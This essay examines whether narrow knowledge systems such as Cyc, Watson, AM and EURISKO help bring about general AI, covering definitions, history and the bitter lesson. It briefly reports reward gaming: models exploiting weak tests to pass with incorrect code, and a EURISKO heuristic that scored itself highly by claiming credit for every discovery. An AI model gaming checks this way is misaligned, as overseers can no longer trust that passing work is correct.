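# Whether narrow knowledge systems can contribute to building artificial general intelligence

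## What counts as a narrow knowledge system, and what would it mean for one to help?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. A narrow system is AI that is competent only at certain tasks or kinds of task, such as playing chess. Some narrow systems are also knowledge systems, meaning that their strength lies in storing knowledge and answering from it. Researchers have built such systems since the 1960s, and they still disagree about whether this work leads towards general intelligence or is separate from it. The disagreement now extends to language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, because people disagree about how narrow those are.

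### Where the terms come from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races. He meant machines, conscious or not, that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle.

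The name in use today arose separately in about 2002, as Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI with the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that too controversial and asked friends by email for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. The term "narrow AI" was already in use. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it as the opposite of "strong AI", a term Goertzel wanted to avoid, partly because its usual opposite, "weak AI", seemed an odd label for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

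Definitions of AGI differ. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, require median human performance on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter, quoted by Bergmann and Downie (2024) in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, which designs AI tests, defines AGI in its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that outperformed humans at most paid work but needed far more practice than they do to learn anything new could meet OpenAI's standard and fail ARC Prize's. A forecast made under one definition therefore does not carry over to another.

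### Expert systems and language models

An expert system is a program that answers questions in one field by applying hand-written rules. Its builders interview specialists and turn what they learn into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A separate component, the inference engine, finds the rules whose conditions match the facts of a case, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats. It can also work backwards, from a possible answer to the facts that would support it. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. It gained knowledge only when somebody wrote another rule. Cyc, begun in 1984, extended hand-written knowledge to common sense. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, drew mostly on a large store of text.

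A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Given the start of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the word or piece that actually came next. The network learns facts in this way, without anyone entering them by hand, because they improve its predictions.

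Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this stage of training, distinguishes two sources for the score: an ordinary program that checks the answer, and a second neural network that estimates how much people would like it. The checking program takes almost no computing power to run, gives the same answer the same score every time, and produces a score that is harder to raise with flattery, but it only works on tasks that a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main ones: mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs, factual questions with answers in a database, and games. Even on these tasks, a model can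 sometimes exploit a weak test to pass with incorrect code.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

In the plainest sense, a narrow system is confined to one subject. Examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. How narrow a system is does not determine how well it performs. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that grades performance and breadth separately. The version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places Deep Blue at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish above all humans. It classes all three as narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two categories of breadth and propose five degrees of generality.

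A language model of 2026 clearly covers a broad range of subjects. It can discuss tax law, translate a poem and repair a program in one conversation. Some researchers think this breadth already amounts to AGI. Bergmann and Downie cite Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig for that view, along with the DeepMind group's reply that breadth counts only when performance is good enough. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes a similar argument by Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, based on a series of increasingly demanding tests. In response, it argues that such a series proves general intelligence only if each test measures what people think it measures.

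Watson shows a different limit. It could answer questions on a huge range of topics, but it couldn't learn new skills. Programmers would have had to write new code before it could play even a simple board game. Goertzel treats this as typical of narrow AI in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), since people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure such a system when the context changes a little. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) bases its definition on who does the adapting, so a system that requires a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that requires ten, however capable either may be. By that standard, the book classes most foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, as narrow.

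That classification looks too harsh for the best models of late 2026, at least within a single session. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and then on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, at 100%. But the games are small worlds with fixed rules, and Astra's best score was 99.9% when it could keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it chose to carry forward. Learning that lasts beyond a session is harder still. Some experts interviewed for *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, thought AGI impossible without models that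 keep improving from experience after release, and current models arguably have no natural way of doing so on their own. A language model is thus much less narrow in learning than Watson was, though what it learns in one session does not by itself make it better in the next.

The third use of "narrow" is the criticism that today's models are strong only on tasks whose results a program can check automatically. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems constructed a blow-up proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. These achievements give the criticism some support because they are all in mathematics or code. AISI gives the usual explanation, that easy checking provides developers with a dependable training signal. By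 contrast, a strategic decision may take years to show results, and even then nobody can say for certain which action caused them.

"Only" is too strong, however. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) argues that this claim confuses being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and puts the lag on harder-to-check tasks at a couple of years. Checkability also depends partly on the model attempting the task. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong forum essay, describes a test in which twelve models tried to reproduce a 2018 AI safety experiment and each attempt was marked against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5 when judged simply as right or wrong, but the models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, and the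 task would have looked uncheckable. This is one task with three attempts per model, so it shows that hidden progress can happen but not how common it is.

The models also have weaknesses on tasks where answers are easy to check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to succeed every time across repeated tries and close variants. A program could easily check the number of mugs, so something else explains those failures, mostly trouble with seeing.

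### Four ways of helping

A narrow system might become part of the general one. Bergmann and Downie describe designs in which a central model, often a language model, hands sub-tasks to specialist models. A specialist can be very narrow. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code during a maze game with guards, the model wrote three programs that would be useless outside that game: one to find routes, one to handle combat and one to model the moving patrols.

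A narrow system might also help by teaching another model. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another. More broadly, AI systems can write or select training data for their successors, which Genewein and colleagues think is plausibly happening already. Another example is the checker for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its result, valid or invalid, can serve as the score from which a far more general model learns, even though the checker cannot hold a conversation or judge whether a theorem is interesting.

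A narrow system used as a tool speeds up research and need not be part of the finished product. For example, an AI might only rewrite low-level code so that chips waste less time during training. Developers then get more training from the same chips, and the resulting model may be better at everything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of loop by separating the capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop's strength is how much improved algorithms raise the research capability, multiplied by how much that capability raises the rate of further improvements. Broad capabilities do not enter the calculation, so in principle a system that is poor at most jobs could accelerate AI research.

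The same model shows how the acceleration could stall or stay narrow. If code already uses the chips at 50% efficiency, rewriting it can at most double that efficiency. Algorithms might also keep improving while broad abilities lag, for instance because the data those abilities require is scarce.

Finally, a narrow system can help through spillover, where the system itself contributes nothing to its successors but the methods, people or money around it do. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that fixed rules made games a manageable first subject for AI. Learning by trial and error from wins and losses matured in games before developers applied it to language models. Google DeepMind, whose researchers built AlphaGo for the board game Go, now builds the Gemini language models. Cunningham and colleagues observe that an AI company's growing revenue pays for more chips and data, and they consider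 it self-evident that this is already happening.

### Sooner than otherwise, and what that is evidence of

A system helps to bring about AGI if AGI arrives sooner with it than it would have without it, whether or not sooner is better. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. The comparison also has to include the work that people would have done instead of building it. For example, a programmer who spent the 1980s writing medical rules was not working on neural networks during that time. How much this delayed AGI depends on the alternative. The delay may be very small if a hospital paid for the work and would never have funded basic research.

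Language models raise the same issue on a larger scale. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, whom Bergmann and Downie quote, argued that a system trained on language alone would never come near human intelligence. If they are right, the talent and computing power going into language models could be delaying AGI, unless enough of the chips, methods and revenue carry over to whatever approach works. Leading models now train on images too, so the objection no longer fits them exactly. A list of useful things that narrow systems have done cannot settle whether they delay AGI, because it leaves out what the same people would have done instead.

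Whether narrow systems help cause AGI is a separate question from whether progress on them shows that AGI is near, though people often confuse the two. Either can be true without the other. A program that improves the layout of computer chips makes computing cheaper and so may bring AGI forward a little, but it is almost no evidence of how far off AGI is. Now suppose that faster computers improve chess programs and, separately, the research that will lead to AGI. Chess ratings would then rise as AGI approached, even though deleting every chess program would not delay it. Narrow progress is evidence that AGI is near only to the extent that we would expect more of it if AGI were near than if it were far away.

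Todd makes both kinds of claim in one essay. One is that rapid improvement, even at philosophical argument, is evidence that the remaining gaps will soon close. The other is causal, as Todd suggests that finding more efficient learning algorithms is probably itself a checkable task, so AI might manage it in as little as a year. AI might find those algorithms even if models were improving slowly at philosophy, and a shortage of chips for experiments could hold back the search even if they were improving fast.

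## What did Cyc and Watson contribute?

Cyc and Watson both applied stored knowledge to a wide range of subjects, but only Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, hoped his system would become generally intelligent. Lenat started Cyc in 1984, after two of his earlier programs, AM and EURISKO, had each run out of things to discover. IBM built Watson to win a quiz show and then to sell the technology to businesses.

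### AM and EURISKO

AM, the Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project of 1976. He gave it about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. One heuristic was to generalise concepts with very few known examples, since a slightly looser concept might be more interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks, repeatedly carried out the one with the highest score, and added any new concepts and tasks that resulted. It reached the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lenat had to recognise these results himself, because AM did not contain the names mathematicians use for them.

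AM then stopped producing new results. By Lenat's count, each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries, so a few hundred heuristics should yield about as many discoveries. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown traced the limit to AM's inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Haase recalls in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines very close, but no line of automated mathematicians followed.

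EURISKO could also revise its own heuristics, and in *EURISKO* Lenat describes how he extended the approach to several subjects besides mathematics. Its most famous success came in 1981 in a tournament of the space-battle game *Traveller*, in which each player designs a fleet on a fixed budget. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO won with a fleet of 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. Lenat had checked the program's work every morning and deleted heuristics he thought bad, and he gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. The program could go badly wrong when left alone. One heuristic it invented earned a nearly perfect score by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable conjecture. EURISKO also stopped making progress eventually, because it needed heuristics for inventing heuristics and had only a limited number of them.

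Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argued that both programs stalled because they knew too little at the start. But Lenat and Brown had also pointed to the programming language, Lisp. A small change to a mathematical function written in Lisp often gives another meaningful function, but a small change to a heuristic usually gives nonsense. If that was the main problem, a better way of representing heuristics might have helped more than the extra facts Lenat chose to pursue.

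### The plan for Cyc

Edward Feigenbaum had helped to build DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of molecules, and the 1987 paper uses it to show how far knowledge can narrow a search. For one chemical formula, the constraints of three-dimensional space left 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about how atoms bond cut the number to 14,715,814, and rules for reading mass spectra cut it to 1,284,792. General chemistry reduced it to 1,074,648, and rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left one. This knowledge removed the need to search through millions of candidates, whereas a faster computer would only have searched them sooner.

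An expert system fails abruptly outside its own field. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a program for diagnosing skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and concludes that it has measles. A person in an unfamiliar situation falls back on more general knowledge or on analogy. Lenat and Feigenbaum argue that connecting hundreds of expert systems would not supply this ability, because each one simplifies matters such as time and belief in its own way, and that the systems would first need a large shared body of common sense.

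Reading requires common sense, so a machine that has none cannot acquire it just by reading. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the example of police who arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence", where "they" means the police. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same. Lenat thought statistics about which words occur together could never settle such cases. He proposed to "prime the pump" by having people write roughly a million basic facts and rules by hand, which would give the machine enough knowledge to learn more by reading.

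The plan therefore had three stages. Staff would enter knowledge by hand until reading became the faster way to add it. The system would then read until it reached the limits of human knowledge, and after that it would learn by making its own discoveries. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the first stage would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They expected to need fewer than a million frames, each a bundle of facts about one concept. One estimate behind this figure was 900,000, based on 30,000 encyclopedia articles with 30 frames each. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky arrived at another, 800,000, by assuming that people store four new items an hour over the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood.

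The paper estimates that entering knowledge by hand and learning by reading might each take a decade and together produce human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. It acknowledges that this is speculative. It calls the evidence that knowledge is important overwhelming, but offers only "suggestive evidence" that anyone could complete the programme within the century. Its claims about alternatives are much less cautious, and it lists "If only our neural net were big enough" among wishes that the world does not grant.

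### What Cyc knows and how it reasons

Cyc's staff went through encyclopedia articles and wrote down what each author had assumed the reader already knew. Lenat's 1995 examples of the results include:

- People eat only while they are awake.
- A person's nose is normally visible to others, but the heart is not.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

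The staff entered such statements in a formal language based on logic, so that a program could combine them. For example, Cyc might contain the statements that surgeons are doctors and that masons are builders. It also has a general rule that two professions are probably unrelated unless one is a special case of the other. If asked whether a surgeon is likely to be a mason, the program finds that neither profession is a special case of the other and answers no, so nobody has to enter that fact. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations in 1995, and Lenat estimated that this one rule saved the staff from entering about a million others.

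Most everyday facts have exceptions. For instance, you usually can't see a person's heart, but you can during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treats most assertions as true by default and attaches each to one or more contexts, such as ordinary daylight or total darkness. Early versions also gave every assertion a numerical certainty. Lenat's team dropped this because dozens of people were inventing numbers that interacted across hundreds of thousands of rules. Instead, Cyc collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. By 1995 a prototype could use this kind of reasoning to find errors in databases, such as an employee recorded as hired before being born.

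### How far the plan got

By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years on Cyc and entered roughly a million assertions about 100,000 concepts. Lenat had expected Cyc to start learning from text at that size, and he wrote that it was approaching that point. He kept pushing the date back. In 2001 he predicted that Cyc would know as much as a typical person by 2007. In 2016 he said it was more or less done and turned to selling it.

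Yuxi Liu's April 2025 essay on Cyc, published in *Yuxi on the Wired* and subtitled "Obituary for the greatest monument to logical AGI", draws on archival research. It concludes that after 40 years, 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, Cyc had not reached intellectual maturity and showed no evidence of general intelligence. Academics found the system difficult to use, and it never proved itself on public benchmarks. Its known commercial uses resemble the database and expert-system work that companies such as Oracle and IBM also sell. The secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, makes Cyc harder to judge, but Cycorp would have had every reason to show that its system had begun to teach itself if it had.

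Cyc took ten times the planned labour and four times the planned money, before adjusting for inflation, over a much longer period than planned, but large projects often overrun. The more serious problem is that Cyc passed a million assertions and went on to thirty million without learning to extend itself by reading. Lenat could always reply that the threshold was higher than he had thought, and he raised it more than once, but each increase made the original argument harder to test.

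Lenat had never promised success. He wrote in 1995 that he had begun "knowing we had little chance of success" but had seen no alternative. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as saying that anyone with a 2–10% chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it. Cyc also had customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the company Lucid was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to return suitable patients and its reasoning for each. That reasoning would be valuable in a hospital, where people need to check it. But engineers had to add medical knowledge and build a new interface for the job, much as they would for any expert system.

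Stephen Wolfram, who built a rival kind of knowledge system, is more generous to Cyc in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). He agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, and regards Cyc as a magnificent experiment that showed the need to go beyond logic. His system, Wolfram Alpha, opened to the public in 2009. It translates a question into a calculation and runs it on data that its staff have collected and checked. For example, it can calculate a planet's position from equations, without a chain of everyday facts about planets. Wolfram Alpha became much more widely useful than Cyc, but it too depends on people to add new abilities.

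### How Watson answered a clue

*Jeopardy!* contestants have seconds to decide whether to answer a clue, and they lose money if they are wrong. One example in *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", to which the answer is Nixon. The paper reports that IBM's existing question-answering system got 13% of 500 old clues right. About 20 people then spent three years building its replacement, Watson.

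Watson first analysed the clue to work out what kind of thing the answer must be and how the words related to each other. Here the answer had to be a person who had been pardoned. Watson then searched its own store of encyclopedias, news articles, literary works and other text, with no connection to the internet, and extracted several hundred possible answers. This step limited its performance, because for about 15% of clues the right answer was not among the top 250 candidates, and later steps were unlikely to recover it.

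A quick filter reduced the candidates to about a hundred. Watson then searched again for each one, adding the candidate to the query, and found passages such as "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 programs scored this evidence. One counted shared words and gave Ford and Nixon almost the same score, since both names are in the sentence. Another compared grammatical structure and gave Nixon a higher score, because the answer had to be the person who was pardoned. Others checked dates or geography. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in 1594, the date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

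Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined all the scores into a single confidence figure. People had written the scoring programs, but machine learning on old clues with known answers set how much each one counted. If the confidence was high enough, Watson pressed the buzzer. The whole process took two hours per clue on one processor, so IBM spread the work over 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to three to five seconds. At the time of the 2010 paper, Watson could answer the 70% of clues it was most confident about and get about 85% of those right.

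Watson's design had very little in common with Cyc's. Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues, because the clues covered too many kinds of relationship and phrased them in too many ways. It did use some hand-built knowledge as evidence, including lists of categories and rules about places and dates. But a scorer based on such knowledge could be wrong quite often and still help, because Watson combined its scores with those from dozens of others.

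### Toronto

In February 2011, Watson played two televised matches against the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. It dominated the first match but got the last clue wrong. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle of that war. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????". IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* explains that the five question marks signalled very low confidence.

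Watson had the relevant ability, since the 2010 paper describes a geographical check that counts against Sydney when a question asks for an Asian city. But David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained that category names only weakly suggest the type of answer, so Watson gave them little weight. eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* reports his view that Watson would have favoured American cities more if the clue itself had included the words "U.S. city". Several American towns are also called Toronto, which added to the difficulty.

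The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?*, by a former colleague of the team, reports that the engineers had once used categories to exclude answers, which would have eliminated Toronto. They switched this off because Watson got more clues right without it, since so many categories are jokes or puns. The final category is never a joke, which a regular viewer could notice unaided, but Watson needed an engineer to think of it.

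IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* reports that the mistake cost Watson only $947 and that it finished the match with $35,734, against $10,400 for Rutter and $4,800 for Jennings. Players bet before they see the final clue, so the small bet was not a sign of low confidence in "Toronto." Over both matches, Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600.

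IBM then took the technology into medicine, where it struggled. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a system to advise cancer doctors and halted the project before it reached routine use. Part of the difficulty may have been the lack of an archive of cancer cases with agreed best treatments, comparable to the decades of *Jeopardy!* clues with agreed answers. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business to an investment firm. A year later it reused the name for watsonx, a platform for working with language models.

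Goertzel concluded that Watson's technologies might serve inside an AGI, but only within a framework built for learning. IBM's own experiments support this, because they showed that the system was quite adaptable but relied mostly on people to adapt it. In 2008 the team tried Watson's underlying system on a different set of questions, taken from a government-run competition, and it got about 35% right. After engineers spent a few weeks adding components designed for those questions and retraining the part that ranked answers, the score rose above 60%.

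### What later AI inherited

Language models and Watson both draw on encyclopedias, news and web pages, and a chatbot that searches for documents before it answers is doing something similar to Watson's first steps. But Watson's builders did not create Wikipedia or the web, and companies would have trained models on them without Watson. The quiz show itself had a clearer influence. Researchers later turned archived *Jeopardy!* clues into SearchQA, a set of questions for training and testing neural networks, though other trivia collections could have served the same purpose.

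The best example of hand-built knowledge that helped is WordNet, a dictionary-like database that groups English words by meaning, which Watson also used. In 2009 researchers used its categories to organise ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. A neural network's win in the 2012 ImageNet competition persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously. WordNet only had to supply a well-organised list of categories for the photographs, which required no reasoning about the things in them.

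Later work seems to have made almost no use of Cyc's millions of logical rules. Cycorp released a small part of them as OpenCyc, but few people built on it, and the company withdrew it in 2017. Lenat was right that a system must know a lot about the world to understand ordinary sentences, but wrong about how it would have to acquire that knowledge. By about 2020 language models could correctly interpret most sentences like the one about police and demonstrators, although nobody had entered the million rules. By learning to predict text, they had acquired much of the common sense that Lenat thought a machine would need before it could learn from text. A model can start by learning which words tend to occur together and build on that.

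It is hard to argue that AGI will arrive much sooner because of Cyc and Watson. They may have helped indirectly, by training researchers or attracting money to AI, but today's models don't rely on their main technical ideas. Cyc also took 2,000 person-years of skilled work, though few of the people doing it in the 1980s would otherwise have been training large neural networks.

### The bitter lesson and Lenat's reply

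Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered a general explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and the programs are eventually overtaken by search and learning, general methods that make better use of growing computing power. The lesson is bitter because so much careful work turns out to be unnecessary. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

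Cyc fits this account well because its growth depended on the number of people writing rules, and faster computers could do little to speed it up. Watson fits it partly. Ferrucci and colleagues reported in 2010 that progress was slowing because the remaining problems were very difficult or affected only a few clues, which is the levelling-off that Sutton describes. But Watson also relied heavily on computing power and learned how to weigh its evidence. It beat the champions in 2011, years before large language models existed, so hand-built components were probably the right choice for winning at the time.

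The bitter lesson is a limited explanation. Sutton selected examples where general methods had won, and general methods could not have beaten Cyc in 1984, when computers were far too slow and there was little digital text. Language models also rely on human knowledge, but they learn it from what people have written, without needing people to translate it into rules. The lesson also doesn't imply that logic is useless to a model that has learned to use it.

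This last point is close to Lenat's own reply. Shortly before his death in 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which argues that language models could learn from Cyc. The paper lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including explaining its reasoning, weighing arguments for and against a conclusion, and keeping track of what other people believe. Lenat and Marcus argue that language models are fluent and broad but reason unreliably, while Cyc reasons dependably but is hard to extend. They propose that a system like Cyc could catch a model's false statements and derive further conclusions from true ones. It could also supply training text, a kind of teaching discussed later. In return, language models could suggest new rules for Cyc, easing the bottleneck that had held it back for decades.

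The proposal is sensible, but it included no experiment showing that a model combined with Cyc does better than the same model alone. Models have also become much better at reasoning since 2023 without Cyc. The proposal's idea of pairing a fluent model with a strict logical checker has held up best, and AI systems now produce proofs in Lean in roughly this way. This works because mathematicians can state exactly what a proof must establish. Common sense is harder to check because most of its rules have exceptions and somebody has to decide which context applies.

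## Is progress on narrow systems progress towards general intelligence?

Deep Blue won praise as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM later called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collected these descriptions in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), along with a similar one of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Of the three systems, only GPT-3 led directly to the most general systems of 2026.

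Sceptics and their opponents could both be right, because they mostly argue about different claims. Sceptics mostly deny that success on a narrow task is evidence that AGI is near, while their opponents mostly argue that narrow work helps bring AGI about.

### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, used the name "first-step fallacy" for the belief that early success puts a project on course for its goal. He also gave an example of a problem that such a project might meet later, the sentence "The box was in the pen". An English speaker takes "pen" to mean a playpen, because a box is too big to fit in a writing pen. A translation program can improve steadily at vocabulary and grammar without getting any closer to making that inference.

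The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fallacy central to his criticism of AI. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he compares it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on. Mitchell quotes a similar comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

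Early success alone is weak evidence that a research programme will eventually succeed. It is good evidence only if the remaining problems resemble the ones already solved, and people rarely know at the start whether they do. AI's history supports this. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Funding fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after expert systems and other promising methods had failed to work beyond the problems they were first applied to.

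But weak evidence that a method will succeed is not evidence that it will fail. The comparison to a monkey climbing trees to reach the Moon is persuasive because we know how people got there. In 1965 nobody knew how to build AGI, so nobody could be sure which methods wouldn't lead to it. Dreyfus goes further, claiming that there is no reason to think we are making progress towards AI, or even that AI is possible. That claim needs a separate argument. His was that early researchers based their programs on a mistaken philosophy of mind, and so looked for the rules and representations behind thought. This is a serious objection to Cyc, but it applies much less clearly to a neural network that learns from text without anyone writing rules for it.

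Slowing progress may be a sign that an approach will not lead to general intelligence, but this sign is mainly useful in hindsight. AM ran out of discoveries, and Watson's engineers found each improvement harder than the last. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Mitchell quotes, adds that faster computers can hide the problem, because they keep improving results whether or not the underlying approach is right.

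### Shortcuts that do not carry over

Mitchell doubts the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises this assumption as the idea that progress in one domain of AI is ultimately progress towards AI that works in all of them. One of her reasons for doubt is shortcut learning, in which a network finds a pattern that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons, so it can score highly without having the ability that people think the score measures. For example, a network could learn to identify cows by the grass behind them and then fail on a cow standing on a beach.

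The names of tests make this worse. By 2021, machines had beaten human scores on tests with names such as "Reading Comprehension Dataset", and news outlets reported that computers were getting better than people at reading. Mitchell points out that these tests covered only limited versions of the skills in their names. People also judge how hard a task is by how hard they find it themselves, so they are impressed by a program that plays Go but hardly notice the skill they use to walk along a crowded pavement, which is much harder to program.

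Results from 2026 support her warning about test scores, but they also show that a low score can mislead people about a model's abilities just as a high one can. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, yet it scored poorly on the simple puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. This seemed to show that success at something people find hard reveals little about ability at things they find easy. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as that grew long. In one game, Sol completed all six levels, whereas no leading model had got past the first under the official set-up.

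Mitchell's other main reason was that nobody yet knew how to give machines common-sense knowledge. She also listed "conversational companions" among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and language models have since acquired much of the everyday knowledge she had in mind. Mitchell had not ruled this out, since she wrote that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough. Her paper gives good reason to distrust claims that a narrow system is a first step towards general intelligence, but little help in identifying the systems that are.

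Peter Voss, who runs an AI company, argues in *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI* that the quickest way to solve a well-defined problem is to put the designer's own intelligence into the program. Engineers writing software to read car number plates, for example, can assume a fixed format and a small set of characters, which makes the program cheaper and more accurate but useless for reading anything else. Other teams take different shortcuts and store their data in different ways, so their programs are hard to combine. Voss adds that general intelligence requires abilities such as memory, reasoning and learning on the spot, which engineers cannot simply add afterwards.

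Watson fits this description well, since its engineers had to build new components when they gave it a different kind of question. Language models fit it badly, because developers began with text predictors and later added step-by-step reasoning, tools and a working memory. OpenAI's two settings are almost literally bolted-on memory, and they worked. Learning that lasts from one session to the next has been harder to add, so Voss may still be right about that.

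Voss also expected commercial pressure to favour narrow products, because a dedicated machine will beat an equally powerful general one at its own task. Dedicated machines may well perform better, but a company must pay to develop each one separately. Once a single language model could draft letters, write code and answer customers, selling it to everybody became a better business than building a separate program for each job, so commercial pressure now strongly favours general systems, at least in software.

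### Simple parts and spillovers

Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of AI, once shared the sceptics' intuition. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, most of which dates from 2014, he recalls studying machine learning and concluding that AI programs were "just a bunch of hacks". Cognitive science changed his mind, because brains also seemed to consist of algorithms that look unintelligent up close, and he came to see the difference between narrow AI and a brain as one of degree. He thought that a great deal of narrow work, joined in the right ways, could plausibly produce broad AI.

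The first half of this argument is strong. If simple parts can produce a mind in a brain, then we can't rule out a program as part of a mind just because its own parts are simple. The second half depends on combining the parts "in the right ways", which can be hard even when many of the parts are available. Chemists can make many of the ordinary molecules in a living cell but still cannot assemble a cell from scratch. Tomasik did not claim that the assembly would be quick, and he put the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75%, assuming no major disasters.

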